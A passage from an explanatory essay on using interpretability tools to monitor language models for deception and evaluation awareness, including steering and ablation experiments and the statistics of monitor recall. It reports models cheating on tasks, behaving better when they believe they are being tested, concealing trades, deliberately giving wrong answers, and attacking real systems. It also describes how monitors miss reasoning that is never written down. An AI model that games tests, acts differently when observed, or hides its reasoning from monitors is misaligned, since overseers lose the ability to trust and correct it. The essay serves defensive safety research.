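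One way around these problems is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues consider this promising because such statements are easier to produce, though it still requires knowing what the model believes. They suggest it would also catch strategic deception, since deceiving requires the ability to say false things knowingly. That seems too optimistic, because a model can mislead with carefully chosen true statements, and every sentence in the loan summaries might have been true.

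For some monitors, the distinction between a strategy and a habit doesn't matter. A bank would want to know that its trading bot was concealing insider trades even if the bot was only playing a role. The distinction matters when people use such a test to predict whether a detector will work on a more capable model that deceives its developers for its own ends.

### Reading evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It raises the same question of whether a signal reflects the text or the model's view of its own situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) studies it with a method that produces a description instead of a single activation. One language model describes an internal state in text, and another tries to rebuild the state from that text.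 Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but didn't write this down. Other methods supported the findings.

According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions indicated evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. As a detector of tests, the method therefore had 26% recall on this benchmark and a low false-alarm rate. The figures are weaker evidence of what the model believed, because the descriptions could also reflect text features typical of benchmarks.

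Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing three more cases: a real user's bug report in the format of a benchmark, a test disguised as an ordinary request, and a request to help design a benchmark. A signal for the model's belief that it is being tested should follow what the model has reason to think, even when that is wrong. It should therefore be present if the model mistakes the bug report for a test, and absent if it mistakes the disguised test for an ordinary request. It should also be absent when the model is only helping a colleague write a test for another system.

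Good reconstructions don't guarantee that the descriptions are true, because the words can apparently encode a model's internal state without describing it correctly. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed the guesses about a model's thoughts that researchers use to start training. On Qwen2.5-7B, a version that started from entirely implausible guesses reconstructed the internal states nearly as well as the normal version, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

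Some descriptions are easy to check against what the model does next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives an example in which the description of Opus 4.6's state partway through a couplet indicated that the model planned to end the rhyme with "rabbit". The finished line shows whether it did. A statement such as "this is probably a test" can't be checked as directly, so researchers need the contrast cases and several methods that could fail in different ways.

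### From awareness to behaviour

A feature can represent something correctly and still have no effect on the behaviour in question. To show that the feature drives the behaviour, one has to change the feature. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a "code error" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet on code without a bug, the model produced a false error message. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the correct code would have given.

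Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, includes a measure of evaluation awareness that sounds causal. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 had such a score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

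*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these scores don't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The definition requires that the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice", but the judge infers this from a transcript and a set of readouts. The model might have made the same choice without the awareness. The 43% is reasonable evidence of how often a judge finds a plausible connection, but weak evidence of how often the awareness changed what the model did.

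Researchers could measure the difference with an intervention that suppresses the feature in audits where it is active. They would compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in unedited runs, then repeat the test with random directions of similar strength. Anthropic tried something like this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Steering against representations of evaluation awareness made misaligned behaviour more common in some tests, which suggests that the model's good conduct there depended partly on recognising a test. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

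Another option is to change the text. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line to the start of the prompt to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the earlier Fable 5.1. The author calls the work tentative and chose this line because it was the most revealing change in an earlier study.

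This is good evidence that the line affected Fable 5.2's behaviour, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. The line might also have worked by suggesting that the reader cared about good conduct. To test a particular evaluation-awareness feature, one could suppress it with and without the line. Here are some invented results, combined with the two real rates:

| | Without the line | With the line |
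|---|---|---|
| Feature left alone | 34% cheat | 7% cheat |
| Feature suppressed | 34% cheat | 28% cheat |

The line lowers cheating by 27 percentage points when the feature is left alone but by only 6 when it is suppressed, so the feature would account for about 78% of the line's effect. If suppression instead raised cheating equally with and without the line, it would have some general effect on cheating, and the experiment would provide no evidence that the feature carries the information in the line. Either way, the researchers would need to check that suppression hadn't activated a hidden pathway.

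### Removing a behaviour

Evidence that a feature drives a behaviour doesn't show that removing the feature will stop the behaviour, because other features may have the same effect. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, came fairly close to showing that removal stops a behaviour in a narrow case. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer.

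They traced the drop to features that respond to harm, which interacted with a refusal feature and reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Steering negatively with that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93% and reduced the number of wrong answers caused by the harmful statement from 67 to 9.

The result, which Goel and colleagues present as preliminary, strongly suggests that the feature was involved in most of the errors. But negative steering can push a feature's contribution below zero, so it doesn't necessarily show what would happen if the feature were merely absent. Zero-ablation would test that directly. The remaining 9 errors may have another cause, or the steering may have been too weak on those questions.

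The experiment also provides evidence against strategic deception. The model's accuracy of 48.1% on two-option questions is about what guessing would produce, whereas a model that knew the answers and consistently tried to mislead a dangerous user would score close to zero. The attention results fit a simpler account, in which the refusal feature interferes with finding the answer. When Smith and colleagues put similar pressure on Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so to frustrate the plan, which also doesn't fit well with an attempt to deceive. The same test can thus involve different behaviour in different models, and an ablation that works in one may not work in another.

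Showing that an intervention has removed a rare behaviour also takes many tests. Suppose a model lies on 1% of prompts, and researchers see no lies in 300 independent runs after ablating a feature. If the true rate were still 1%, they would see no lies about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can therefore only just rule out a rate of 1%, and the true rate could still be slightly below that. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 runs without a lie. The prompts also have to represent how people will use the model, since the ablated feature might cause lies about money while another causes lies about failed code.

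### When the feature is silent

People often want a monitor to establish that a model is behaving well, which means drawing a conclusion from the absence of alarms. In the example with a million passages, the feature does not fire on 980,936, and only 100 of those involve deception, so the absence of an alarm is correct 99.99% of the time. But deception is so rare that a feature that never fired would be correct 99.9% of the time. Recall is the figure that matters, and at 90% recall the feature misses one deceptive passage in ten.

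A feature can have high overall recall and still miss every case of one kind. Suppose the model writes out its intention to deceive in 90 of the 100 deceptive test cases, and the feature fires on exactly those 90. Its recall is 90% overall but zero on the other 10. If the model leaves its intention unwritten in half of the deceptive cases in deployment, the feature will catch only 50% of all deceptive cases. If it doesn't fire, that will be no evidence against unwritten deception, which a person reading the model's reasoning would also miss.

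Smith and colleagues explain why test sets tend to have this gap. A written intention to deceive is the clearest evidence for labelling a case as deceptive, and the most sophisticated known examples of deception in models at the time all involved written reasoning. If researchers label cases using only that reasoning, they will label every case of unwritten deception as honest. If a detector caught such a case, the test would count that as a false alarm, and a detector that only recognised words about deception would score well.

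By the same calculation as for removal, a detector that catches 30 out of 30 independent cases could still miss nearly 10% in the long run. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent cases with no misses. Researchers would need that many for each kind of deception they wanted to rule out, and 300 variations on one insider-trading scenario would not be independent.

SAEs add the risk that the dictionary has no feature for the concept. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent a concept without its own feature by combining broader ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York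 state" together identify New York City. An unusual form of deception might similarly activate a combination of features that nobody is monitoring.

### Monitors in production

Internal monitors are now part of ordinary safety work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift at Anthropic from trying to explain networks completely towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The company runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

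This is urgent mainly because models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Internal monitors are therefore most valuable when reasoning is unwritten, which is also when their recall is hardest to measure. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

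Lindsey's team also investigates incidents, including some in which Claude attacked real computer systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or on what led it to act, and the two questions require different evidence. If a feature for "this is only a simulation" fired just before an attack, and contrast cases support that label, investigators have a reason to think the model misjudged its situation. To find out whether the misjudgement led to the attack, they would have to rerun the episode with the feature suppressed, many times if the model's choices vary from run to run.

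For a production monitor, the most useful addition would be a regular test of recall. A company could insert known cases of misbehaviour into the monitor's input and count how many it detects, with separate counts for written and unwritten cases. It could also have people review a random sample of the passages that caused no alarm. But if 0.1% of passages contained deception and recall were 90%, reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 of those passages to find one missed case, so most of the evidence about recall would have to come from the inserted cases.
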